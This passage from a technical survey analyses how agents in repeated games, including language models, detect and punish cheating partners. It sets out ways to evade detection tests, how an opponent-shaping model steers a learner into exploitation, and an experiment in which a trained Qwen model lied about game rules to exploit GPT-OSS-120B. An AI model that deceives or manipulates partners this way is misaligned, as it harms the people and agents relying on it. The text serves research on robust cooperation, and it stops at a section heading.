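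Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game, however long it lasts. In Markov games, their test compares a target policy with a suspected alternative. After each action, it multiplies a running score by the probability of that action under the alternative, divided by its probability under the target. If the partner follows the target policy, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

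In the example at the start of this section, a cooperator appears to defect with probability 0.1 and the cheat with probability 0.3. Each apparent defection therefore triples the score, and each apparent cooperation multiplies it by about 0.78. By the formula, the test catches this cheat after 20 to 27 rounds on average. For a cheat that defects half as often, the average is 68 to 83 rounds if the test's alternative hypothesis matches that cheat's defection rate.

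Detection time grows roughly with the square of how subtle the cheating is. Gauthier and colleagues confirmed this in a small soccer game and in a predator-prey game where the strength of the suspect's deviation was unknown and the test averaged over many possibilities. A patient cheat can therefore gain more by being subtle. Each defection gains 2 points, so the first cheat gains 10 to 13 points before the test catches it, and the second gains 17 to 21.

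Neither of their tests could simply replace amTFT's. The test for Markov games requires a known target policy and, like Grim, would flag a harmless change of route. The test for repeated matrix games uses payoffs instead, but it checks whether players could have gained by changing their action in a single round. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma always could have, so the test would flag mutual cooperation and accept mutual defection.

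### What a guarantee would have to state

Capitaine and colleagues show what a guarantee with imperfect detection can look like. Their theorem concerns players who test each other and punish forever after an alarm. Let γ be the largest probability of ever punishing cooperators, and $\bar t$ the longest expected time to detect any deviation larger than ε. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each player then earns at least 1 − γ times the agreed payoff *v*, and gains at most ε + γ by deviating, provided that

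$$\delta^{\bar t} \ge \frac{u_{\max} - (1-\gamma)v}{u_{\max} - u_P},$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the highest payoff in the game and $u_P$ the payoff under punishment.

Payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 illustrate how much patience this requires. With γ = 5%, the right side is about 0.54, so δ must be at least 0.97 if detection takes 20 rounds and at least 0.994 if it takes 100. With perfect detection, a δ of 0.5 would be enough. For ε = γ = 5%, one part of the general bound on detection time is already about 12,000 rounds, although real tests may be much faster. Even then, the theorem would allow a partner to gain up to half a point per round on the original scale.

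The test that limits all false alarms covers only partners that deviate at a constant rate. A partner that first cooperates for a long time builds up evidence in its favor and can then defect for a while before the test detects it. In the running-score example, 100 rounds of cooperation would lengthen the average detection time from about 20 rounds to about 95. Testing each batch of rounds separately removes this advantage, but every batch adds another chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm is bound to happen in an endless game.

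A partner that knows the test can adapt its behavior to it, but this doesn't always hurt the tester. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the tested party knows how strict the test is and decides whether to take it. If the test is strict enough, it is worth taking only for those who are better than the required baseline, so nobody below the baseline passes by luck. A partner in a social dilemma has more options, since it can adjust how often it defects, as L-TFT's exploiter does. A designer should therefore assume that the partner knows the rule and its settings, and state the most the partner could gain.

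For a simple agent, we can state the guarantees and their assumptions. If amTFT plays the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 5, five-round punishments and perfect observation, its rule means it never punishes a constant cooperator. Without discounting, a partner that knows the rule can gain at most 4 points over steady cooperation, by defecting twice and then stopping. If the partner also knows when the game ends, it can gain 6 points by defecting in the last three rounds. If the agent mistakes a tenth of cooperative moves for defections, it punishes a constant cooperator about once every 35 rounds, and the partner loses 15 points each time.

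## Partners that learn or change their behavior

The amTFT theorem covers every strategy a partner could follow, including strategies that change over time. It assumes that the partner already knows which behavior earns the most reward and that the agent's way of responding stays fixed. CCC's guarantee relies more on steady behavior, because it concerns averages that settle in the long run.

These assumptions can fail when a partner deliberately changes its behavior, is still learning, or influences what the agent itself learns.

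### Saving up credit with CCC

CCC averages its reward over the whole game, so each round of mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points, adds to its surplus above the threshold of 2.85. A partner can later defect, and CCC will keep cooperating until that surplus is gone.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate for 10,000 rounds, so that the agent has 30,000 points. If the partner then defects *n* times in a row, the agent earns nothing in those rounds and keeps cooperating as long as

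$$\frac{30{,}000}{10{,}000 + n} > 2.85.$$

This holds up to *n* = 526. A partner that defects 526 times and then returns to cooperation is never punished. It gains 1,052 points compared with steady cooperation, while the agent loses 1,578. The version of CCC with two thresholds does no better, because the average never falls below the lower one. Peysakhovich and Lerer do not discuss this case, but these figures follow from their published rule.

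In general, every 19 rounds of cooperation allow the partner one defection without penalty, so saving up defections gains it no more over the whole game than spreading them out. But if the partner saves them up, the agent's losses come all at once, after a record of unbroken cooperation, and the game may end before the partner has to cooperate again. The partner need not have planned this. If its owner replaces a cooperative program with a selfish one, the new program can use the defections the old one saved up.

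amTFT does not have this weakness in the prisoner's dilemma, because 10,000 cooperative rounds leave its tally unchanged.

CCC could limit the credit by averaging only the last 100 rounds. A partner could then defect about 5 times in any 100 rounds, but could not save up more defections. When rewards are random, however, bad luck would keep setting off punishments, because a 100-round average does not become steadier as the game goes on. The proof that a cooperator is eventually safe from punishment relies on the whole-game average becoming steadier.

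### A partner that has not yet learned to cooperate

An incentive to cooperate changes a partner's behavior only once the partner has discovered it. Suppose a learner defects in its first 3,000 rounds. If it had cooperated, both players would have earned 9,000 points. The agents' rules give these totals instead:

| Agent | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2,999 | 3,004 |
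| CCC | 2,999 | 3,004 |
| amTFT, *k* = 2 | 2,000 | 7,000 |

With tit-for-tat or CCC, the two players lose almost equally from the learner's ignorance, but with amTFT the agent takes most of the loss. The learner loses only 2,000 points by not cooperating, while the agent loses 7,000, including 1,000 that it could have kept by always defecting. The learner also has a weaker signal to learn from, because it earns 2.33 per round by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

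CCC has a different problem. It is slow to respond when a defecting partner starts to cooperate. After 3,000 rounds of defection, the partner would have to cooperate for 2,582 rounds before the agent did the same. A learner that tries cooperation for a few hundred rounds sees its reward drop from 1 per round to 0 and goes back to defecting. By the theorem, cooperation does bring a higher reward in the long run, but this learner stops too early to receive it. Averaging over only the last 100 rounds would shorten the wait to 47 rounds, and tit-for-tat rewards cooperation in the next round.

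Whether a learning partner should learn to cooperate also depends on the discount factor (δ) its designer chose. amTFT's two-round punishment deters only partners with a δ of at least about 0.62. Further training would only make a partner with δ = 0.5 defect more consistently.

Even a learner with a clear incentive may fail to learn its best response. In one experiment in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), the discount factor was 0.2, so low that the learner should always have defected. It learned grim trigger instead, because it did not visit some situations often enough to estimate their value correctly. That mistake favored cooperation, but a similar one could as easily favor defection.

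### Learning equilibrium

If both players are still learning, their designers are in effect playing a game in which each chooses a learning algorithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) argued in *Efficient learning equilibrium* that the algorithms themselves should be in equilibrium. Earlier researchers had mostly studied whether learners converge to an equilibrium if they all use the same method. But different designers may use different methods, and a designer who can gain by switching to another method has a reason to do so.

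Brafman and Tennenholtz treat a learning algorithm as a strategy for a repeated game whose payoffs the players do not know at first. Let $U_i(M, \pi, \rho)$ be player *i*'s long-run average reward when the players use algorithms π and ρ in game *M*. The pair is a learning equilibrium if, for every game *M* in the class and all alternative algorithms π′ and ρ′,

$$U_1(M, \pi', \rho) \le U_1(M, \pi, \rho) \quad \text{and} \quad U_2(M, \pi, \rho') \le U_2(M, \pi, \rho).$$

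This requirement is demanding because it applies to every game. An algorithm that always plays the equilibrium of one particular game would fail, because it has to do well without anyone knowing in advance which game it will play.

A finite loss does not affect a long-run average, so Brafman and Tennenholtz also define an efficient version with a time limit. Within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision, both players must earn close to what they would in an equilibrium of the known game. A player that switches algorithms may gain more at first, but within a similar number of rounds after the switch, its average must be at most slightly higher than if it had not switched.

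They prove that such a pair exists whenever each player can see the other's actions and payoffs. Their algorithm first tries every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma this takes four rounds, in which one player cooperates twice and then defects twice while the other alternates. Both players then know the payoffs and play an equilibrium of the one-shot game. If either departs from the plan, the other punishes it.

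A learning equilibrium does not by itself mean cooperation, because the equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Brafman and Tennenholtz get cooperation from a second version of learning equilibrium, in which players aim for the highest total payoff. This version also exists when players see everything.

If a player can see its partner's actions but not the partner's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), an earlier version of the paper, mentions an exception for games in which both players always get the same payoff. A partner's hidden payoffs are thus an obstacle for agents that learn during play as well as for those trained in advance.

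Standard learning methods don't meet the definition. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) shows that fictitious play, which responds to the frequencies of the other player's past actions, is not even approximately in equilibrium with itself. The same is true of regret matching, which favors actions that would have done better in the past.

### Foolproof cooperative learning

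*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) extended learning equilibrium from repeated matrix games to repeated Markov games, in which each run of the game is a stage. In the prisoner's dilemma a stage is one round, and in the paper's grid games it ends when a player reaches a reward or after 30 steps. The paper's algorithm, FCL, learns both how to cooperate and how to retaliate during play.

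With *N* players, each FCL agent learns 2*N* + 1 Q functions, which makes five in a two-player game:

- $Q^c$ estimates the players' total reward if everybody cooperates.
- $Q^d_j$, one for each player *j*, estimates what *j* can earn by defecting while the others cooperate.
- $Q^r_j$, also one for each player, estimates the most *j* can earn while the others try to keep its reward as low as possible.

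After each step, the agent moves every estimate part of the way toward a target made up of the latest reward and the value of the next state *s′*:

$$\begin{aligned} Q^c &: \; \textstyle\sum_i r_i + \delta \max_a Q^c(s', a) \\ Q^d_j &: \; r_j + \delta V^d_j(s') \\ Q^r_j &: \; r_j + \delta V^r_j(s') \end{aligned}$$

Here $V^d_j$ is the best that player *j* can do against cooperators, and $V^r_j$ the best it can do against retaliation. (The paper prints the total reward in the second target, but only *j*'s own reward fits its description of $V^d_j$.)

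A policy with the highest total reward may divide it very unequally, so FCL rotates the players' roles from stage to stage. In one test game, a prisoner's dilemma with the temptation payoff raised to 10, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets −3. Taking turns as the defector gives each player an average of 3.5. Jacq and colleagues prove that rotation always gives the worst-off player as much as possible in a symmetric game. Each player gets an equal share of the highest total, so raising the minimum would require exceeding that total.

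#### How many times to retaliate

When a player defects, the others retaliate for *K* stages:

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{V^d - V^c}{V^c - V^r} \right\rceil,$$

where $V^c$ is the player's payoff from cooperation and the brackets mean rounding up. The numerator is what one defection gains, and the denominator is what one stage of retaliation costs. A player that defects once and then suffers *K* retaliations averages $(V^d + KV^r)/(K+1)$, which by the choice of *K* is at most $V^c$.

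In the standard dilemma the three values are 5, 3 and 1, so *K* = 1. A partner that defects, suffers one retaliation and defects again averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating. The partner has no reason to prefer either, but the agent earns 3 per round if the partner cooperates and 0.5 if it follows this pattern of defection. If the partner discounts later stages at all, it prefers to defect.

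Such a tie occurs whenever the fraction is a whole number before rounding. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma that Jacq and colleagues tested, with values 0, −1 and −2, and in their game of chicken, with values 3, 2 and 1. They report that adding one retaliation to the formula made FCL significantly more robust to selfish learners. They do not explain why, but the ties are a likely reason. With *K* = 2, the defector in the standard dilemma averages 2.33, the same as against amTFT with a two-round punishment.

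#### The theorem

Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. When everybody uses it, the agents explore at times they all know, so nobody mistakes exploration for defection. They keep trying every action in every state, so their estimates converge by a standard result for Q-learning. From some point on, they all cooperate whenever they are not exploring.

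If one player uses a different algorithm but keeps trying every action in every state, the others still learn the correct values, and their retaliation keeps its average payoff outside exploration at or below the cooperative payoff. If it stops trying some actions in some states, the others learn only about the part of the game it still visits. That part is also symmetric, so the same argument limits the player to the payoff from cooperating within it, which cannot exceed the payoff from cooperating in the full game.

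FCL does not punish anything that happens during exploration, so the proof must also account for what a defector gains while the others explore. If a defector loses *L* per step outside exploration and gains *G* per step during it, the proof requires an exploration rate of at most *L*/(*L* + *G*). In the standard dilemma, always defecting against random play earns 3, while also playing at random earns 2.25, so *G* is 0.75. With *K* = 1, the tie makes *L* zero, so the permitted rate is zero. With *K* = 2, the extra retaliation raises *L* to about 0.67, so the agents could spend up to 47% of the time exploring in order to learn.

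A subtler cheat can defect only during exploration and cooperate the rest of the time. This player loses nothing and gains 0.75 points in each exploratory round. The published argument does not cover this case when the exploration rate is fixed. The theorem still holds if the agents never stop exploring but their exploration rate falls toward zero, because the gain then disappears from the long-run average.

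The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The game is symmetric and repeats forever, and players care about their average payoff per stage.
- It has finitely many states and actions, and its rewards are bounded and not random.
- Every player sees all actions and all rewards, and knows when a new stage begins.
- The FCL agents know one another's exploration times.
- Only one player deviates. Several players that defect together would have to be punished for longer, as a single opponent.

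These conditions are reasonable for a team that agrees on its rules in advance. For agents from different companies meeting for the first time, the shared exploration times are probably the hardest condition to satisfy. Jacq and colleagues say that agents that cannot communicate would have to estimate whether a deviation was exploration or selfishness, which L-TFT tries to do with its statistical test.

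#### The experiments

Jacq and colleagues paired FCL with a Q-learner, a policy-gradient learner (which adjusts its policy directly) and another FCL agent, and averaged scores over 20 runs. In the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, the selfish learners did well at first but later earned less than an FCL agent in the same position. In rock-paper-scissors, FCL learned to play at random and all agents averaged zero.

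The four grid games showed the same pattern, and again no selfish learner earned more against FCL than FCL did. In one of them, Temptation, a player can take 20 points immediately, in which case the other player loses 10, or wait for 40, in which case the other loses 20. If both wait, they get 20 each, and if both take the smaller reward, they get 10 each.

In a three-player game, players could share a cake, rob it or poison it. Sharing gave each player a third, while a lone robber got half. A Q-learner facing two FCL agents learned to share. The formula again gives *K* = 1, but without a tie, because a robber that then faces two poisoners averages only a quarter of a cake.

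These results show that the retaliation is clear enough for simple learners to learn from. Jacq and colleagues did not test a partner with information about when FCL would explore, or one that acted to influence what FCL learned.

### Extortion

A partner can also profit from the fact that the agent learns. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that fix a relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of them cooperates with these probabilities:

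| Outcome of the last round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The extorter's average $s_X$ and the other player's average $s_Y$ then always satisfy

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

The extorter's average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the other player's. The other player earns the most by cooperating in every round. The extorter then defects in 4 out of 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while the other player averages 1.91. If the other player always defects, both average 1.

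A learner that only tries to raise its own score therefore gives in to extortion. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners against an extorter that demanded a surplus five times theirs. All ten ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extorter 3.94 and the learner 1.59. They did not prove that every learner would do the same. The extorter also has reason to limit its demand. As the multiple it demands grows, its best score approaches 4.33, but the learner's approaches 1, so the learner has less and less reason to cooperate.

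A frozen tit-for-tat agent cannot give in to an extorter. Its rule keeps the two long-run average payoffs equal, and the only equal averages that satisfy the extorter's equation are 1 and 1. Both therefore get 1 per round, although cooperation would have earned the extorter 3 and submitting would have earned the agent 1.91. Refusing to submit protects the agent only if the partner recognizes that the agent will never submit and therefore cooperates.

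Extortion can work on people as well. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs. In long games where the people knew they were playing a program, extortion earned more than a generous strategy. More than half of the extortionate players earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. But *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

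### Learned opponent shaping

An extorter follows one fixed rule and waits for the other player to adapt, whereas a shaper chooses its actions to influence what the other player learns and can change its own behavior as the learner changes. An early shaping method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), calculated the opponent's next policy update. It required detailed knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and predicted only a short way ahead.

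*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits. In its method, M-FOS, each move is a choice of policy for a whole episode, after which the opponent updates its own policy and M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS trains on sequences of 100 such updates to learn which choices bring the most reward over the entire sequence, and it needs no formula for the opponent's updates.

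Lu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the L-TFT experiments, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. M-FOS and its opponents had these average scores:

| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and takes small steps toward higher reward. Against M-FOS, its reward fell below −2, which it could have secured by always defecting. No extorter with a fixed rule could push a player that responds optimally below that level. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then kept switching between an extortionate policy and defection. The learner was always adjusting to what M-FOS had just done, so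 it never caught up with its changes.

The result against LOLA is less robust. The table gives the better of two training methods for each opponent, and only the one based on a genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The other roughly tied, −1.03 to −1.02. M-FOS also had access to its opponent's exact policy in these games, as a real partner rarely would. In a 3 × 3 version of Coins, it had access only to past play, yet scored 44.3 against a PPO learner that scored −24.6.

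Learning to shape an opponent may require a great deal of training. *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts M-FOS for mathematical analysis and derives an exponential sample complexity for the adapted version. Shaping therefore remains practical in small games but requires far more training in large ones.

#### Shaping a language model

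*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Two copies, a learner and a shaper, played a prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. The learner received the last round as input and updated after each episode. The shaper also received a count of all earlier outcomes, such as how often both had cooperated. It updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for effects that lasted beyond one episode.

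Two ordinary learners ended up at mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round. The shaper averaged 3.96 points, and its learner averaged 0.10. These scores imply a temptation payoff of 4 in this version, so the shaper was earning nearly the maximum. The learner was cooperating with a partner that almost always defected, although it could have earned ten times as much by defecting.

Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 in each case. During training, it held its cooperation rate steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly lowered it. An ordinary learner given a summary of the episode so far did not learn to shape its opponent, so the extra information alone does not explain the result.

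The same method can produce cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, it led the learner to cooperate with it, and the learner averaged 2.86. The experiments used one small model and simple two-action games, so they do not show how easily an agent could steer a larger model or one that can discuss its plans with its partner.

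### How continued learning removes protection

The most direct evidence comes from M-MAML, a learner that first trains a good starting policy and then keeps updating it during play. Lu and colleagues found that it usually started close to tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat that never changed, M-FOS could have averaged at most −1 in the long run, by cooperating. Against M-MAML, it averaged −0.67 with one training method and −0.84 with the other, both better than −1. M-FOS could train M-MAML to abandon a starting strategy that was nearly right for defending itself.

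A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent and its partner play the standard dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. The partner defects in the first 13 rounds of every episode. It cooperates in the last 7 if the agent has put up with this, but if the agent has defected even once, it keeps defecting to the end. Each episode then has one of these outcomes:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's total | Partner's total |
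|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 60 | 60 |
| Tit-for-tat | Demands 13 free defections | 19 | 24 |
| Always cooperates | Demands 13 free defections | 21 | 86 |

Against a frozen tit-for-tat agent, the demand never works, and the partner loses 36 points per episode by making it. An agent that learns from experience comes to submit, because it earns 21 by submitting and 19 by retaliating. The partner then earns 86 per episode, 26 more than by honest cooperation. If the agent takes 100 episodes to give in, the partner makes up its losses after another 139. The demand is profitable because the agent learns, even though the agent learns correctly which response earns it more.

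An agent can also lose its defenses without any partner trying to remove them. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyzes pairs of learners that remember only the last round. Two cooperative strategies, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, are stable under learning, but tit-for-tat is not. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. The instability of tit-for-tat fits the earlier calculation that, when two tit-for-tat players meet, a player earns more by ignoring an accidental defection than by retaliating. An agent that keeps maximizing its own reward would therefore tend to stop retaliating, and a partner could then exploit it.

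amTFT and CCC avoid this because their designers fix both policies and the switching rule before the game. Advantage Alignment can have the same benefit once training is over. Piche and colleagues report that a learner which trained against their frozen agent did not exploit it.

An agent can keep this protection and still learn. FCL continues to learn what each action is worth, but its retaliation rule is built into the algorithm, so experience cannot change it. A shaper could still try to distort FCL's estimates of those values, for example by avoiding parts of the game, but it could not teach FCL that retaliation is not worthwhile. Nobody appears to have tested M-FOS or its successors against FCL, amTFT or CCC.

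Freezing an agent during a game also does not help if its owner later retrains it on records of its games. The agent then learns between versions instead of between episodes, and a patient partner could shape it in the same way. Garcia Segura and colleagues raise this concern about language models that continue to train on data from their interactions. To stay protected, such an agent would need a retaliation rule that retraining cannot alter, or its owner would have to check after each update that it still retaliates.

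## Testing an agent by training a partner to exploit it

The amTFT theorem assumes exact policies and exact debits, and no such theorem covers agents trained with Advantage Alignment or RQA. Researchers often test such agents by stopping their learning and training a selfish partner against them. Because the agent's rule is fixed, the partner can learn with any standard single-agent method. If the partner ends up with more reward than it would get by cooperating, it has found a way to exploit the agent.

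### amTFT as a teacher

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this test in Coins, calling the frozen agent the Teacher and its partner the Learner. A Learner that faced the pure cooperative policy learned to take every coin. A Learner that faced the defecting policy did too, but much more slowly, because a trained defector reaches the coins so fast that a beginner gets few. A Learner that faced amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than they did when the Teacher was a defector.

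The same retraining failed in Pong. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that the threat of switching to the defecting policy works only on a learner that discounts the future very little, and that their training algorithm was unstable with so little discounting.

A rough calculation from the published scores and settings shows that the threat of defection was too weak in Pong to deter a partner from scoring. Two defectors in Pong each lose about 6 points per 1,000 steps. With δ = 0.99, the value Lerer and Peysakhovich used to train their Pong policies, a player loses a discounted total of only 0.6 points even if mutual defection is permanent, less than the 1 point it gains by scoring. The threat would work only with δ above about 0.994. In Coins, the players collect a coin roughly every 13 steps, and each loses about half a point per coin when cooperation breaks down. With the δ of 0.98 used there,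 the total loss is about 1.9 points, more than the 1 point gained by stealing a coin. The failure in Pong is therefore not evidence for or against amTFT's resistance to exploitation.

### Advantage Alignment with language models

Piche and colleagues carried out a more extensive version of the test with language models and three games:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The instructions call the moves A and B and never name the game, so that a model cannot simply recall what it has read about it.
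- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both see all the values. Each player asks for a number of items of each type. If the requests exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to what they asked for.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each and then make their requests. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round, so lies come to light.

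In Trust-and-Split, two players who always ask for all ten coins get five each. Those five coins are worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the player with the losing hand, an average of 27.5 per round. If the player with the losing hand always asks for nothing instead, the other earns 100, and over many rounds both average 50.

Piche and colleagues first trained several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with an ordinary method in which each copy learned only from its own reward. All the models became greedy in all three games. The researchers then turned to Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks.

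#### The update rule

At each step *t*, Advantage Alignment changes the agent's policy by an amount proportional to

$$\Big(A^1_t + \beta\,\delta\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \delta^{\,t-k} A^1_k\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_1(a_t).$$

The parts are as follows:

- $\nabla \log \pi_1(a_t)$ is the direction of change that makes the agent's action at step *t* more likely. The bracket determines how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite one.
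- $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage, its gain over what it could expect. On its own, this term gives ordinary selfish learning.
- $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage at the same step.
- The sum adds up the agent's own past advantages and gives recent ones more weight.
- β sets how much the second term counts.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was 2, the sum is 1.8 and the second term is 1.62. The bracket is 0.62, so the update makes cooperation more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the bracket is −2.62, and the update makes cooperation less likely.

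The second term is a product, so it is also positive when both players do badly. Piche and colleagues found that every run with β = 0 ended in greedy play, but that with a large β, agents could increase this term by lowering their own advantages. They therefore used the smallest β that reliably led away from greedy play.

The agent also played an older version of itself in half of its training games, and advantages were estimated by comparing games that began from the same random seed. Agents trained without the older opponents became greedy in Split No-Comm, and those trained without the seed comparison made almost no progress in Trust-and-Split.

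#### Results against fixed partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, in eight separate runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies and cooperators and lost only the first round to a defector. These are the average payoffs per round in the other games:

| Players | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
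| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 44.9, 37.1 | 134.0, 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment, defector | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |
| Cooperator, defector | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |

Against a defector in Trust-and-Split, an Advantage Alignment agent earns 1.3 less than another defector would, while a cooperator earns 10 less. The Advantage Alignment agent's partner earns more by cooperating (37.1) than by constantly defecting (30.0).

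The agents also partly exploit partners that cooperate unconditionally, because the rule's selfish term rewards taking advantage of a partner that never retaliates. Tit-for-tat would not exploit such a partner.

The averages include two runs out of eight in each of these two games that ended in greedy play. If those agents behaved like the defectors in the table, the other six in Trust-and-Split averaged about 43 when playing cooperators, who averaged about 44. The two failed runs could therefore account for all of the apparent exploitation in that game. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still leaves the other six ahead of the cooperators, by about 131 to 114. Against defectors in Trust-and-Split, the six would have averaged 25.8 to the defectors' 30.8, so including the failed runs makes the method look slightly safer than its successful agents are.

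The method also failed to transfer to another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, and its output became malformed in all three runs. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the update rule may not be the cause.

#### Learners against frozen agents

For the frozen-agent test, Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen model in Trust-and-Split. Its first partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model did badly at first but began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic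 instead of considering whether its partner was lying. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner after about 150 steps.

Learners trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate instead of exploiting them. These results are averages over eight runs, compared with three for GPT-OSS-120B. The same learning method successfully attacked the other models, which shows that it can find an exploit in this game.

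These results do not show that a learner can find a weakness that offers only a small gain. A reciprocal agent in a ten-round game has an obvious weakness in the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. If the frozen agent still cooperates then, a learner with the losing hand can ask for all ten coins, gaining 5 points and costing the agent 50. Over the whole game and both possible hands, this averages to a gain of only 0.25 points per round for the learner and a loss of 2.5 for the agent. A learner could easily miss such a small gain, and it would hardly show in a curve of average rewards.

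Piche and colleagues say they tested robustness by experiment and offer no analytic worst-case guarantee. They note that such a guarantee is hard to define when the players' interests partly coincide.

### What a failed attack shows

If a learner *L* faces a frozen agent *X*, its payoff cannot exceed that of the best possible partner:

$$U_2(X, L) \le \max_Y U_2(X, Y).$$

A successful attack proves that a partner can gain by cheating, but a failed one shows only that this learner did not find a way to do so. The learner's gain is therefore a lower bound on the most a partner could gain, which may be much higher.

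Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, makes the gap easy to calculate. Suppose the learner has no memory, so that all it can learn is how often to defect. If it defects with probability *x*, its long-run average works out to

$$(1 - x^2)(3 + 2x) + x^3,$$

which is highest when *x* is about 0.29. The possible partners then compare as follows:

| Partner of tit-for-two-tats | Partner's average per round |
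|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 |
| Always cooperates | 3.00 |
| Best learner without memory | 3.30 |
| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | 4.00 |

The learner gains by cheating, but it gets less than a third of the possible gain. Against amTFT with τ = 5 and five-round punishments, a learner without memory would find no way to gain, because every fixed rate of defection earns less than cooperation. A partner that can count could still gain 4 points by defecting twice and then stopping. The networks that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained for Coins took only the current board as input. A learner with such a network could not count the coins it had stolen, so it could not deliberately stay just below amTFT's threshold.

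#### Exploration and training time

A learner may also have a suitable network and still never find the exploit. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained attackers that combined learning with search. They used zero-sum games, and the true exploitability was known in several of them. Against a poker player that always calls, the attacker won 69% of the possible winnings, while a simple poker heuristic won 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the attacker won 99% and the heuristic only 65%. The choice of attacker can therefore change which of two agents looks safer.

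Timbers and colleagues' results in chess and Go are a stronger warning. In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the target but failed against every version with at least twice as much training. They think it had nothing to learn from because it never won a first game. Yet the chess target was weak and could not beat the program Stockfish above level 5. The Go target was a stronger player and beat two established programs in every game, but the attacker learned to defeat it by exploiting its mistakes about how the game is scored at the end.

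Stopping too early has a similar effect. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to buy products from a seller whose policy did not change. The buyer's reward was its share of the difference between its budget and the seller's cost. This reward stalled between the 12th and 20th rounds of training because the buyer's low offers kept ending in deadlock. The buyer then learned to make more acceptable offers and to argue for them, and it was still improving near the 60th round. A tester who stopped at the 20th round would have badly underestimated what the buyer could take from the seller.

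Repeating the attack helps, but only with many runs. If the attack fails eight times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

#### Cheating that looks like cooperation

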